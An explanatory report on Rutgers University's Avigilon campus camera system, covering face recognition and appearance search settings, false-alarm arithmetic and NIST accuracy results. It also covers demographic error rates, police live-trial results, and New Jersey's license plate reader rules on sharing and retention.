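The most secure way to keep face recognition off is to have no license for it. In its face recognition guide for Unity Video, Avigilon (2024) tells administrators that they will not see the face recognition tab until they buy a license. Nobody at the university can turn the feature on without one by changing a setting. A purchase order would normally reveal a new license, but not always, because Control Center 6 also came with demo licenses that let customers try an edition for a limited time before paying.

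If the university already has a license, an administrator can turn on face recognition in a few minutes, without a purchase order, by checking boxes beside the names of cameras. According to the guide, administrators can turn it on only for cameras that are already running appearance search. If Rutgers tested Avigilon's own face recognition under this rule, it must have been running appearance search on the same cameras, and so storing descriptions of the people who walked past them.

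Control Center 6 has a setting that hides the bounding boxes from anyone watching live video. The camera still detects people when the boxes are hidden, so an officer cannot tell from the screen whether the analytics are on.

A university can also leave a function on and restrict who may use it. Administrators do this by placing users in groups that carry permissions, as Motorola Solutions' *Unity Video Privilege Management* describes for its current software. The software still creates the data, so the restriction depends on how well the accounts are managed. In the Control Center 6 manual, Avigilon advises customers to check permissions whenever they merge a new server into a site, because some groups automatically gain access to every device. A multi-year upgrade like Rutgers' might require many of these checks.

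The weakest arrangement is to leave a function licensed, running and open to staff but tell them not to use it. The only safeguard then is the log, the software's automatic record of events. Control Center 6 keeps its log for 90 days or for as long as the video exists, whichever is longer. If Rutgers' system follows the same rule and the university keeps video for only a month or two, the log would have gone back to mid-July 2026 on the day NJ.com published its article. A log from the face recognition test could already be gone, unless someone exported it.

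To assure students that it does not use appearance search, Rutgers could delete the appearance descriptions. Avigilon's *Facial Recognition*, a 2021 flyer, notes that customers can set the software to erase appearance search data and face matches before it erases the video. The university would keep its recordings, but operators could no longer search the older ones by appearance.

### Reisman's argument and the reply

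Dillon Reisman's concern about surveillance creep, in remarks that anntomokorosen reprinted, was that universities "buy into these ecosystems of surveillance". His warning does not depend on anyone at Rutgers having bad intentions.

The argument is strongest as a point about how much easier the purchase makes it to start tracking people. Before the purchase, a university that wanted to trace students across campus would have had to choose a product, find the money and justify the expense, and people could have objected at each step. After the purchase, an administrator can turn the function on in a few minutes. Sooner or later a serious crime will provide a good reason to do so, and the function may stay on after the case is over.

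Customers also have more reason to buy products that work with the ones they already own. NJ Spotlight News reported that the Avigilon cameras in Newark's schools are compatible with the guards' Motorola radios, and that the system will work with sensors that detect vaping and abnormal noise in places without cameras, such as bathrooms.

A single surveillance system can have many uses, as Michigan State University's does. After a shooting on campus, the university set up a security center that receives data from more than 26,600 sources. The center's software can track a person, count a crowd, or look for cars parked without a permit, according to The State News (2024), the university's student newspaper. Few people would spend nearly $10 million just to catch parking violators, but adding that use to an existing system costs very little. This doesn't prove function creep, since the university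 may have planned the parking checks from the beginning.

The usual reply is that almost any modern system includes these features. San Diego State's police told 10News that most large camera systems now include some AI analytics, and that the analytics in theirs only detect blocked or broken cameras. On this view, a vendor's feature list is weak evidence of how a university plans to use the system.

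That is a fair answer to anyone who takes the purchase as evidence of a plan to follow people. It does not answer Reisman, whose argument starts from the same fact. If every system on the market can follow people, then every university that replaces its cameras acquires that ability, and only the university's own rules prevent its use.

The reply is also more convincing for some functions than for others. Appearance search comes with the edition that a university of Rutgers' size needs, so its presence shows little about anyone's intentions. Avigilon's face recognition requires an extra license and deliberate setup, so someone had to decide to test it, and Rutgers could not have done so merely by replacing its cameras.

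### Records that would show what is on

An outsider could check much of this without a map of the cameras. Purchase orders are the easiest place to start, because Avigilon gives each license its own product code. A code ending in -ENT is for the Enterprise edition, -FACE is for face recognition, and -LPR is for plate reading. A -FACE code would show that Rutgers bought face recognition. The lack of one would be weaker evidence that Rutgers has not used it, because the university could have had a trial license.

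Unity Video's settings list the cameras running appearance search on one tab and those running face recognition on another, so Rutgers could publish the two totals without revealing the cameras' locations. It could also disclose how many faces are on its watch lists, how many days it keeps appearance data, which alert rules are active and how many people are allowed to run searches.

Past use is harder to check because only the log can show it. Administrators can save the log as a text file or spreadsheet, and Rutgers could remove names before releasing it. If the log recorded every search, it would show whether anyone had used the features during the months it covered. The software deletes old entries on a schedule, so a late request could miss some of them.

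## How face recognition works and what a test of it involves

Face recognition is the only feature of the system that Rutgers has admitted testing, according to Bergen's letter. Avigilon's version compares faces in live video with a watch list of faces the customer has enrolled, and alerts an operator when it finds a likely match. The best software of this kind now makes very few mistakes, but a test on a public camera still measures the faces of people who never agreed to take part.

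### From a face to an alert

Suppose a university bans a man named Gus from campus after he threatens a professor. An officer first adds Gus's face to a watch list. In its 2021 flyer, Avigilon lists three ways to do this: upload a photograph, pick a face from the results of an appearance search, or find Gus in recorded video. The officer therefore needs only a clear view of Gus from some camera, not an ID photo or a name.

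A week later, Gus walks into the student center. The software finds the face in the picture and aligns it, which means turning and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. It then computes an embedding and compares it with every embedding on the watch list. If a score is above the threshold, the software alerts an operator.

Video gives the software several chances to recognize Gus, who is in view for many frames. But the software may lose track of Gus behind a pillar and then treat Gus as a new person. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a clip in which one woman's appearance leads to three separate searches, only one of which succeeds. Hom, Grother and Ngan work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. agency that tests face recognition software.

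The customer chooses the threshold, a choice that Grother (2026) treats as a matter of policy in *Face Recognition*. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Each developer has its own scale and may change it between versions, so Rutgers could not simply copy a threshold from a police force that uses another product.

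When an alert arrives, Avigilon's software shows the operator the live picture beside the enrolled one. Biometric Update's *Motorola Solutions adds privacy controls to biometric video management software* reports that John Kedzierski, a Motorola Solutions executive, said a trained specialist should verify every potential match. When Motorola Solutions (2019) announced the feature, it gave the example of an alert about a banned person entering a high school and left the next step to the security staff.

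This check only helps if staff are willing to doubt the software. In 2024, London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them several identity documents, South West Londoner reported.

### Three uses of the same comparison

Unlocking a phone is one-to-one verification. The software checks whether the face in front of the camera matches a single enrolled face. The user wants to be recognized and looks straight at the camera, and impostors are rare.

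In live watch-list matching, almost nobody who passes the camera is on the list, and most people aren't trying to be recognized. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that the people harmed by false matches in this case are bystanders.

An investigator can also search after the event by taking a still from a recording and comparing it with a collection of photographs. Police have often set up such searches to return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however low their scores. If the person in the still is not in the collection, all eight candidates are the wrong person, and the investigator has to rule out each of them.

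### How many alerts would be false

A false alarm is an alert about someone who is not on the watch list. The expected number is:

false alarms = passages × enrolled faces × false match rate

A passage is one person walking past one camera once. Suppose a busy entrance has 20,000 passages a day, the watch list has 50 faces, and the false match rate is one in a million. The software makes 20,000 × 50 = 1 million comparisons, so it produces about one false alarm a day.

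Suppose two enrolled people also pass each day and the software recognizes them 90 percent of the time. It then produces an average of 1.8 correct alerts and one false alert a day, so 1.8 / (1.8 + 1), or about 64 percent, of its alerts are correct. More than a third point to the wrong person, even though the software makes only one mistake per million comparisons.

The table shows how this share changes with the length of the list and the number of enrolled people who pass.

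| Enrolled faces | Enrolled people passing per day | Correct alerts per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
| 50 | 1 every ten days | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 200 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 360 | 200 | 64% |

With 10,000 enrolled faces, the entrance produces 200 false alarms a day. If only two enrolled people pass that day, officers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Few enrolled people might pass if a university loaded a large police list of people who mostly live elsewhere. To get back to one false alarm a day, the system would need a false match rate of one in 200 million, and raising the match threshold that far would make the software miss more enrolled people.

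In the last row, the long list works as well as the short one because the people on it are just as likely to walk past the camera. A university that put its own students on the list would be closer to this case. Most of its alerts would be correct, but it would also record where hundreds of people were that day.

The formula is an approximation, and NIST warns that it fails for products that don't compare a face with each enrolled face separately. Some of these products adjust their scores to the whole list, and some can hold the false alarm rate steady as the list grows. False alarms also fall on particular people, which an average doesn't show. A student who looks like Gus may set off an alert every morning, and Gus's identical twin almost certainly would. Grother puts identical twins at 0.7 percent of the U.S. population, which would be about 330 students in New Brunswick.

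### Accuracy in NIST's tests

The leading software makes almost no errors on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15 percent for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, and results have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, says NIST's latest results rank it first at searching police photographs of 12 million people. It made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry on a test that matches visa photographs with pictures taken at the border.

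In a harder test, Grother added a 2004 portrait of Grother to a collection of photographs of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of Grother. One taken in full profile and one in shadow were among those that returned the portrait as the top match with a high score. A few others produced weak matches or none.

NIST's video test is more relevant to a campus because the people in it are moving and often don't look at the camera. Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms in 2024. The table compares the lowest miss rate any algorithm reached in each scene with the best from NIST's 2015 test.

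| Scene | Enrolled faces | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate, one webcam | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space, professional and older cameras | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena, consumer cameras | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport-style concourse, professional cameras | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| News video of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The public-space result suggests that an older camera need not be a serious obstacle if it has a good enough view of faces. The news video was difficult because celebrities often turned their heads and the enrolled pictures were also unposed. A watch list that officers fill with faces from campus recordings would also contain unposed pictures. These figures come from the best algorithm in each scene, whereas a university buys one product and uses it everywhere.

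### Results on real crowds

Police in Britain and Australia have published results from live matching on the street. The false alerts in the table are only those that the police or the agency running the trial judged wrong.

| Place and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |
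| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | 57 |
| Holyhead port, Wales, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 0 | 1 |

Live facial recognition has performed well in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports the 962 arrests, and the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the number of faces and a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent. The watch lists were probably long, since *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* lists a six-hour deployment in Ilford on January 6 that compared about 18,285 faces with 16,843 enrolled ones. That deployment produced 12 alerts, all correct.

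If the earlier lists were about as long, the software made some 50 billion comparisons that year with ten false alerts, or one per five billion. At that rate, the entrance in the example could have 10,000 enrolled faces and only one false alarm every 25 days. The one-in-a-million rate is far too high for the best current systems at a strict threshold. South West Londoner found that false alerts fell from 87.5 percent of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025.

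Controlled tests can measure how often a system misses people on a watch list, which live deployments can't show. Tests of Essex Police's system show that a strict threshold may cause it to miss more people. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that the system caught 89 percent of enrolled people, with one false alarm per 5,700 faces, using a watch list of 18,000. In tests by Cambridge University at a particular threshold, false matches were extremely rare, but the system caught just over half of the people on the list.

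Essex Police have reported no false alarms since April, although at the laboratory's rate the 353,000 faces scanned should have produced about 62. A stricter threshold could explain the difference. The figures come from an announcement by Corsight, the supplier, which also reported 173 alerts and 143 interventions, leaving 30 alerts with no reported follow-up.

The share of alerts that are wrong can be very different from the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. Western Australia's police gave an error rate of 0.00065 percent, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls this a false match rate, but that term normally refers to errors per comparison. The nine false alerts were about 3 percent of the 292 alerts, a rate that matters more to someone an officer has just stopped. Civil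 Liberties Australia disputes the police's calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian.

At the London railway stations, the software scanned more than 500,000 faces in six months and raised one alert, which was false. So 100% of its alerts were wrong, even though it wrongly flagged only one face. Either few people on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed them. The trial cost over £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

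Small trials reveal less about error rates. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in n tries, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The Holyhead trial, which had no false alerts among 7,500 faces, therefore shows only that the false alert rate was below about one in 2,500. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* gives the organizers' target as one in 1,000, which the trial still met. British police guidance also treats about one in 1,000 as acceptable. At the campus entrance in the example, that rate would mean 20 false alarms a day.

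Human review stopped some of the errors in London but apparently none in Western Australia. Of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged, officers left four alone and spoke briefly to six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Western Australia's police commissioner said all nine false alerts there led to an interaction, but none to an arrest.

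### Why a campus camera may do worse

Croydon is the closest parallel to a campus, because the police put cameras on lampposts and buildings instead of vans. Even there, they ran the system in 24 planned operations with officers ready to respond, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A university that turned on face recognition across its existing cameras would be using equipment it had installed for other purposes.

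Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions under which the software can be expected to work. They include the angle of the head, the light, the sharpness and size of the picture, and whether anything covers the face. A passport photographer controls all of these, but a camera above a lobby may get a blurred view of someone looking down at a phone.

Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. In one of Grother's examples, pictures of two different people got a high similarity score when one picture was only 32 by 24 pixels. In another, both of an algorithm's error rates rose as the head turned to the side. Grother advises keeping such pictures out of the software. The face in the old lobby camera's picture, described earlier, was about 5 pixels wide, so a careful operator would exclude that camera.

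Installers can also improve the camera's view of faces. At the New Jersey Institute of Technology's library, Panasonic mounted a monitor overhead so that visitors would look up, according to Biometric Update's *Panasonic tests facial recognition solution at NJIT*. Avigilon's flyer promotes licenses for "as many cameras as possible" instead of a few in special positions. More cameras give the software more chances to catch Gus, but they also increase the number of passages in the formula, so ten entrances like the one in the example would produce ten false alarms a day.

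A careless operator can get poor results from face recognition even if it has worked well elsewhere. NIST cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system generated thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission barred Rite Aid from using such systems for five years.

### Differences by origin, sex and age

The rates of misses and false matches differ between groups for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on the photograph. A camera may underexpose a dark-skinned face or overexpose a fair one, and it may photograph a very tall or short person at a bad angle. Better lighting and camera placement can reduce those errors. False match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, partly because developers train the software on too few faces from some groups.

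NIST lacks detailed data on people's ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in. In the software it has tested, false matches are generally more common among people born in Africa and Asia, among women, and among the oldest and youngest people. At a single threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Many first-year students are in the same age range as the Kenyan women.

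False match rates differ between demographic groups much more with some algorithms than with others. With one algorithm, NIST estimated that the rate for women born in West Africa was about 60 times the rate for women born in Eastern Europe, but with another it was only four times. A buyer therefore needs figures for the particular product, since an industry average would be of little use.

A watch list can turn a small difference in rates into a large difference in false alarms. In an invented example from NIST, the list has 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman with a man. The expected number of false alarms per passage is then:

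- for a woman, 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2
- for a man, 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list walk past, about 200 women and 8 men set off a false alarm, even though most of the enrolled faces are men's. NIST suggests setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alarm rate. That reduces false alarms for that group, but a stricter threshold also makes the system miss more people who are on the list, in every group.

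Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in London were Black. The Metropolitan Police said in its annual report that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were not statistically significant, according to the BBC. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was half and the software treated everyone alike, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18, so chance would be a reasonable explanation. If the share was only a fifth, the same result would occur about one time in 13,000. A watch list with many Black faces could also produce the imbalance without any flaw in the software, because false matches are most common between people of the same group.

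### Avigilon's missing test results

NIST's 2024 video test lists no results under the name Avigilon or Motorola Solutions. The 11 developers who took part include IDEMIA, NEC and Corsight, so the best police systems have public test results on moving crowds, while Avigilon's has none. This is not evidence that Avigilon's software is inaccurate, because NIST runs other face recognition tests and a camera company can license an algorithm that another developer entered under its own name.

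Rutgers could ask Avigilon which algorithm it uses, which version the university has, and whether any independent laboratory has tested it. The version matters because accuracy has improved quickly. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. If Rutgers runs the software on its own servers and delays updates, it could be using an algorithm several years out of date.

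### What a live test does to bystanders

The software computes an embedding for every passing face, even if the watch list holds only five volunteers. A week-long test at the entrance in the example would therefore measure faces on up to 140,000 passages.

Police forces answer this concern by deleting the data quickly. In Western Australia, the software pixelated people who were not on the list and deleted their images immediately. At London's railway stations, the police also delete images of people not on the list immediately. They delete images from alerts within 24 hours but keep ordinary camera footage for 31 days. They notify the public beforehand, post signs and offer a route around the scanning area.

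Deleting the data quickly greatly reduces the risk that someone will steal it or use it for another purpose. But the software has still checked everyone against a list, and Civil Liberties Australia says it did so "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever." A promise of deletion might satisfy a student who mainly fears a permanent record, but it would not satisfy one who objects to being checked.

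A test of Avigilon's own face recognition function could store more data, because appearance search has to run on the same cameras and saves its own descriptions of passers-by.

### How a test with volunteers would work

Rutgers could have tested the software without involving bystanders. It could have closed a corridor, enrolled staff who had agreed to take part, and had them walk past a camera at different speeds, in hats, or while looking at their phones. If the software had recognized them on 90 of 100 passes, its true recognition rate under those conditions would probably have been between 84 and 96 percent. That range is narrow enough to show whether the camera is well placed. NIST used between 50 and 375 people, whom it calls actors, for most of the scenes in its video test.

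False matches are harder to measure this way because they are rare. If 200 other volunteers walked past the camera and the software compared each face with a list of 50, it would make 10,000 comparisons. Finding no errors would show only that the false match rate was below about one in 3,300. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about 3 million comparisons, the number the software would make at the busy entrance in three days.

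An engineer might therefore have a sensible reason to want a real crowd, but NIST recommends running large batches of searches offline, which a university could do with photographs of people who had agreed to such research. If Rutgers only wanted to see whether an alert appeared on the screen, it could have tested this with one volunteer in an empty room.

### What Rutgers has not made public

Neither Bergen's letter nor the NJ.com passages that anntomokorosen reprinted describe how Rutgers ran its test. The table lists the missing details and what each would help determine.

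| Missing detail | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Date and software version | Whether the test belonged to the 2023 demonstration or the 2026 expansion |
| Location and number of cameras | Whether bystanders were in view |
| Length | Roughly how many faces the software measured |
| Enrolled people and the source of their photos | Whether everyone on the watch list had agreed |
| Data kept, and for how long | Whether bystanders' embeddings or appearance descriptions outlasted the test |
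| Threshold and results | Whether Rutgers learned how accurate the system was |
| Recipients of the alerts | Whether officers acted on any match |

Where a test runs and whose faces are enrolled matter most. A test on five consenting employees in a closed office would be a routine equipment check, and the main complaint would be that Rutgers hadn't mentioned it. If Rutgers had used a watch list of banned people at a dormitory entrance, it would have been running live surveillance on residents, even if it called this a test.

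It is also unclear whether face recognition is still on. Bergen wants Rutgers to turn it off before receiving the state grant, which would be unnecessary if the university had already done so after the test.

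## License plate readers and sharing with outside police

License plate readers record the plates of passing cars, and police elsewhere can search those records. The Rutgers police appear in a state audit of agencies that used readers or their data in 2023, the year of the university's first Avigilon order. There is no public evidence that the Avigilon cameras send plate data to Motorola Solutions' database or to any outside police force. However, if the Rutgers police use those cameras to read plates, state rules appear to require them to share the results with other New Jersey police.

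### From a passing car to a record

Suppose a student named Hana drives into a campus parking deck at 8:52 a.m. A camera at the entrance photographs the back of her car. Software finds the plate in the picture and uses optical character recognition to convert its characters into text, K42RBN. It then stores the text with the picture, the time and the camera's location. According to the ACLU of New Jersey's *Your Questions Answered* (2026), newer readers also record a car's make, model, dents and bumper stickers, so an officer may be able to find a car without knowing its plate.

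Next, the software compares K42RBN with a hot list and alerts an officer if it finds a match. New Jersey's attorney general at the time, Platkin (2022), set the state's rules for these lists in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive No. 2022-12*. Police may list stolen cars, cars with expired registrations, missing people, people with arrest warrants, and people who interest investigators but are not suspects. Agencies can load plates in bulk from other databases, including those of the Department of Homeland Security.

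Hana's plate is not on the list, but the system keeps the record. An officer who looks up K42RBN a year later can see that the car entered the deck at 8:52 that morning. One record reveals little, but several months of records from readers around the state could show where Hana sleeps, works and sees a doctor.

If an operator uses appearance search to follow an unknown person to a parked car, the plate can also identify that person by leading to the car's registered owner. Platkin kept a limit from *State v. Donis*, a 1998 New Jersey Supreme Court case, that requires police to have a specific reason to see the personal information linked to a plate.

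### What happens when the software misreads a plate

Small errors add up over a whole plate. If the software read each character correctly a hypothetical 99 percent of the time, it would make a mistake on about 6 in 100 six-character plates (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06).

The ACLU of New Jersey cites a study which found that cameras from Flock Safety, one of the largest plate reader companies, got the state wrong on one plate in ten. That figure does not apply to Avigilon's software. A reader can get the state wrong while reading every character correctly, and because two states can issue the same combination of characters, a New Jersey driver could then trigger an alert for a car stolen in Pennsylvania.

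Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong plate is not on the hot list either. If misreads fall evenly across all possible plates, the expected number of false alerts is:

false alerts = vehicles × misread rate × share of possible plates on the hot list

A plate reader that scans 10,000 vehicles a day at an entrance and misreads 6 percent of them makes 600 errors a day. If one possible plate in 10,000 is on the list, the reader produces a false alert about every 17 days. With a list ten times as long, it produces one about every 40 hours. Adding cars with expired registrations to the list therefore raises the chance that police will stop someone whose plate the software misread.

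A correct reading can also mislead an officer. The owner may have recovered a stolen car that is still on the list, or someone other than the wanted person may be driving. In his directive, Platkin requires agencies to update the lists for fixed readers at least daily. He also warns officers that they may need to confirm that a wanted person is in the car before they can lawfully stop it. In *State v. Parks* (1996), a New Jersey appeals court held that an owner's suspended license did not justify a stop unless the driver generally matched the owner's description.

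These precautions do not always work. The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* reports that inaccurate plate information has contributed to wrongful stops, arrests and detentions around the country. Officers would catch many misreads by comparing the photograph with the software's text before stopping a car, but this would not show them that a list was outdated.

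### What the Rutgers police already use

Lieutenant Adam Polhemus of the New Jersey State Police ran the state's first audit of plate readers, which covered July to December 2023. *2023 Audit of Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Data* (Polhemus, 2024) lists 517 agencies, including the "Rutgers Police Department" and 11 other campus forces, such as those at Princeton, Rowan and Montclair State. The Atlas of Surveillance, an online database of police technology, lists the Rutgers police as having a plate reader program, citing the next audit, which the State Police released in July 2025.

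Neither listing proves that Rutgers owns a reader, because the audit rules also cover departments that only search other agencies' records. The Rutgers police may have their own readers or just accounts on the statewide network. Either way, some Rutgers officers can probably look up where a car has been elsewhere in New Jersey.

The listings also reveal nothing about Avigilon. An -LPR license code in Rutgers' purchase orders would be better evidence.

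The 2024 audit covered 523 agencies, according to Edwards in *New Jersey releases 2024 audit of license plate reader data*. New Jersey has about 530 law enforcement agencies, so nearly all of them use the readers or data from them. *Over 1,500 cameras in New Jersey are part of a nationwide network* (2026), a strongly critical article on the news site NJTODAY.NET, puts the number at about 1,530. The directive calls for a new public report by March 31 each year, but in November 2026 the ACLU of New Jersey was still citing the 2024 audit.

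### How plate records could leave campus

Avigilon's parent company, Motorola Solutions, runs a platform that stores plate records for police. The platform is one possible route for the "pipeline" to outside law enforcement mentioned in the NJ.com passages that anntomokorosen reprinted. Common ownership makes a connection between Avigilon's system and the platform easier to sell and perhaps to set up, but neither Bergen's letter nor the reprinted passages describe one at Rutgers. Unless Rutgers bought Avigilon's cloud product, someone would have to arrange for the plate records to leave the university's own servers.

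Outside police are more likely to get plate data from Rutgers through state rules. Platkin's directive requires New Jersey police agencies to make data from every reader they use available to other agencies through a statewide network within 45 days of deployment. It defines a reader by its function, regardless of manufacturer, so the rule would appear to cover the records if the Rutgers police used an Avigilon camera to read plates in Hana's parking deck. Police in other towns could then search those records without a separate agreement with Rutgers.

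Rutgers might reply that the directive binds law enforcement agencies, and that Identity and Access Management, the office that runs the cameras, is not one. That argument would be reasonable if the office used plate reading only to open parking gates, but much weaker if police officers could search the results, especially since the office and the police report to the same official.

An agency must also give the state coordinator a fixed reader's name, latitude and longitude before installing it. The coordinator should therefore know whether the Rutgers police have registered any. Rutgers could publish the number of readers without revealing their locations.

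Universities in other states can keep more control over their license plate data. Abilene Christian University in Texas put readers at four intersections around its campus in summer 2026. KEDT's *ACU installs license plate readers at campus entrances* (2026) reports that outside police must request data case by case and that the university deletes it after 30 days. Buckley's *UB plans 20 Flock-style cameras this spring amid student privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the University at Buffalo was planning a 60-day trial of 20 similar cameras. The Rutgers police could not copy Abilene Christian's policy because New Jersey requires statewide access and a much longer retention period.

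### What officers may look up

Platkin lets officers use records that matched a hot list for any legitimate law enforcement purpose. Apart from testing the system, they may search the other records, including Hana's, in only three ways.

In a hot-list query, an officer looks for a particular car in past records, perhaps to check an alibi. A crime-scene query finds cars that were near a serious crime around the time it happened. The officer must record which crime justified the search and may not look up everyone who drove through a "high crime area". Crime trend analysis looks for patterns that are not tied to one crime, such as the same car appearing near several burglaries. It needs approval in advance, and to learn the drivers' names, the officer needs either a grand jury subpoena or both a supervisor's approval and specific facts that warrant further investigation.

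Shore News Network reviewed records of 903 searches that police in New Brunswick, the city around Rutgers' largest campus, ran through Flock's system between January and September 2026. The table groups the searches by the reason the officer entered.

| Reason entered | Searches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 241 | 27% |
| Weapons or shots fired | 111 | 12% |
| Stolen vehicles | 95 | 11% |
| Vandalism or other damage | 79 | 9% |
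| Arson | 44 | 5% |
| Theft | 39 | 4% |
| Sex offenses | 37 | 4% |
| Everything else | 257 | 28% |

Hundreds of these searches could reach 300 or more camera networks, so an officer looking for a robber's car in New Brunswick could check records from hundreds of other places at once. This helps if the robber has left town, but it also lets an officer in one city trace people who have never been there.

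Two sergeants ran 705 of the searches, or 78 percent. Shore News Network found no sign of misuse and noted that detectives on major cases would naturally search more than other officers. It also pointed out that its review relied on the reasons officers had entered themselves. An officer who wanted to follow a former partner would be unlikely to give that as the reason for a search.

Police say the readers help them solve serious crimes. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2024) credits readers with helping officers recover stolen cars and break up theft networks. Dallas police told the city council that readers had helped solve 14 murder cases in 2026, according to Police1's *Why cities are rethinking ALPRs*. Edison's police chief told Shore News Network that officers get an alert as soon as a stolen car enters the township.

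These claims are plausible, since many criminals drive and a plate is easy to search for, but they do not account for cases police would have solved without the readers. The benefit to a campus also depends on the type of crime. A reader at a parking deck could help find a stolen car, but would do little to help find a laptop stolen from a library by someone on foot.

### How long New Jersey keeps plate records

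New Jersey police must keep plate records for three years and then delete them, unless they belong to an active investigation or court case. Platkin shortened the period from five years. The directive was still in force in September 2026, according to the MEL Safety Institute's bulletin for police chiefs, *Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

According to the *Franklin Reporter & Advocate* editorial *Franklin Should Pull The Plug On Flock*, officials at a meeting in Franklin Township, near New Brunswick, heard about a 30-day deletion period. A councilwoman then questioned a Flock representative, who conceded that the period in New Jersey was three years.

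The table shows how many records one reader would hold under different rules if it scanned 10,000 vehicles a day.

| Retention period | Who uses or proposes it | Records held |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | New Jersey bill A5483 | 20,000 |
| 7 days | Flock's new recommendation | 70,000 |
| 30 days | Abilene Christian University | 300,000 |
| 90 days | New Jersey bill A5637 | 900,000 |
| 6 months | Proposal in the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll | 1.8 million |
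| 3 years | New Jersey's current rule | 11 million |

*License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) discusses two bills that lawmakers were considering in October 2026. A5483 would require public audits, and A5637 includes rules on warrants and sharing.

A long retention period helps detectives when they identify a suspect or a plate number months after a crime. It also makes the records more useful to a thief or a stalker. Flock has tried to separate these uses with Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular records after the rest expire. The national ACLU told The Spokesman-Review that if ordinary searches caused the system to preserve data, large amounts of location information could be kept longer than the seven days.

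In October 2026, the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, which Rutgers runs, surveyed 1,400 New Jersey residents about license plate readers. News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026) reports that half supported their use and half opposed it. Sixty-six percent favored deleting all plate data after six months instead of three years, while 23 percent opposed the change. Sixty-nine percent said police should need a warrant to look at anyone's plate information.

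News 12 paraphrased the questions, and their exact wording could matter, since a question that mentioned stolen cars or missing children might draw more support. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so there could be a small majority on either side of the even split, but the support for limits is too large to be explained by sampling error. Some of that support must come from people who favor the readers, because if half of respondents support readers and 66 percent want faster deletion, at least 16 percent of all respondents hold both views.

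### Who can get stored campus video

Nearly all of these rules cover plate records, not ordinary video. If a camera films Hana getting out of the car, the picture of the plate may fall under the attorney general's directive while the picture of Hana falls mainly under Rutgers' own policy.

| Question | Plate records held by police | Rutgers' video |
|---|---|---|
| How long? | Three years, then deletion | At least 30 days, with no upper limit |
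| Who can search? | Trained, authorized users at police agencies | Investigators, and staff with accounts |
| Must a search have a written reason? | Yes, unless the record matched a hot list | The policy sets no such rule |
| Who outside can get it? | Other New Jersey police through the network, and others by agreement or court order | Those whose request has the backing of the law "or comparable authority" |

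Rutgers police have the easiest access to the footage, while city police would have to request it. The university's policy, read strictly, would require city police to bring a subpoena or court order, but the phrase "comparable authority" may allow less formal requests. A Rutgers officer working on a joint investigation could also watch the footage without a request from the city.

The retention period also limits what video a court can obtain. If Rutgers deletes a recording after 30 days, a subpoena that arrives on day 45 will produce nothing unless someone has exported a copy. An exported copy can stay in a case file long after the original is deleted.

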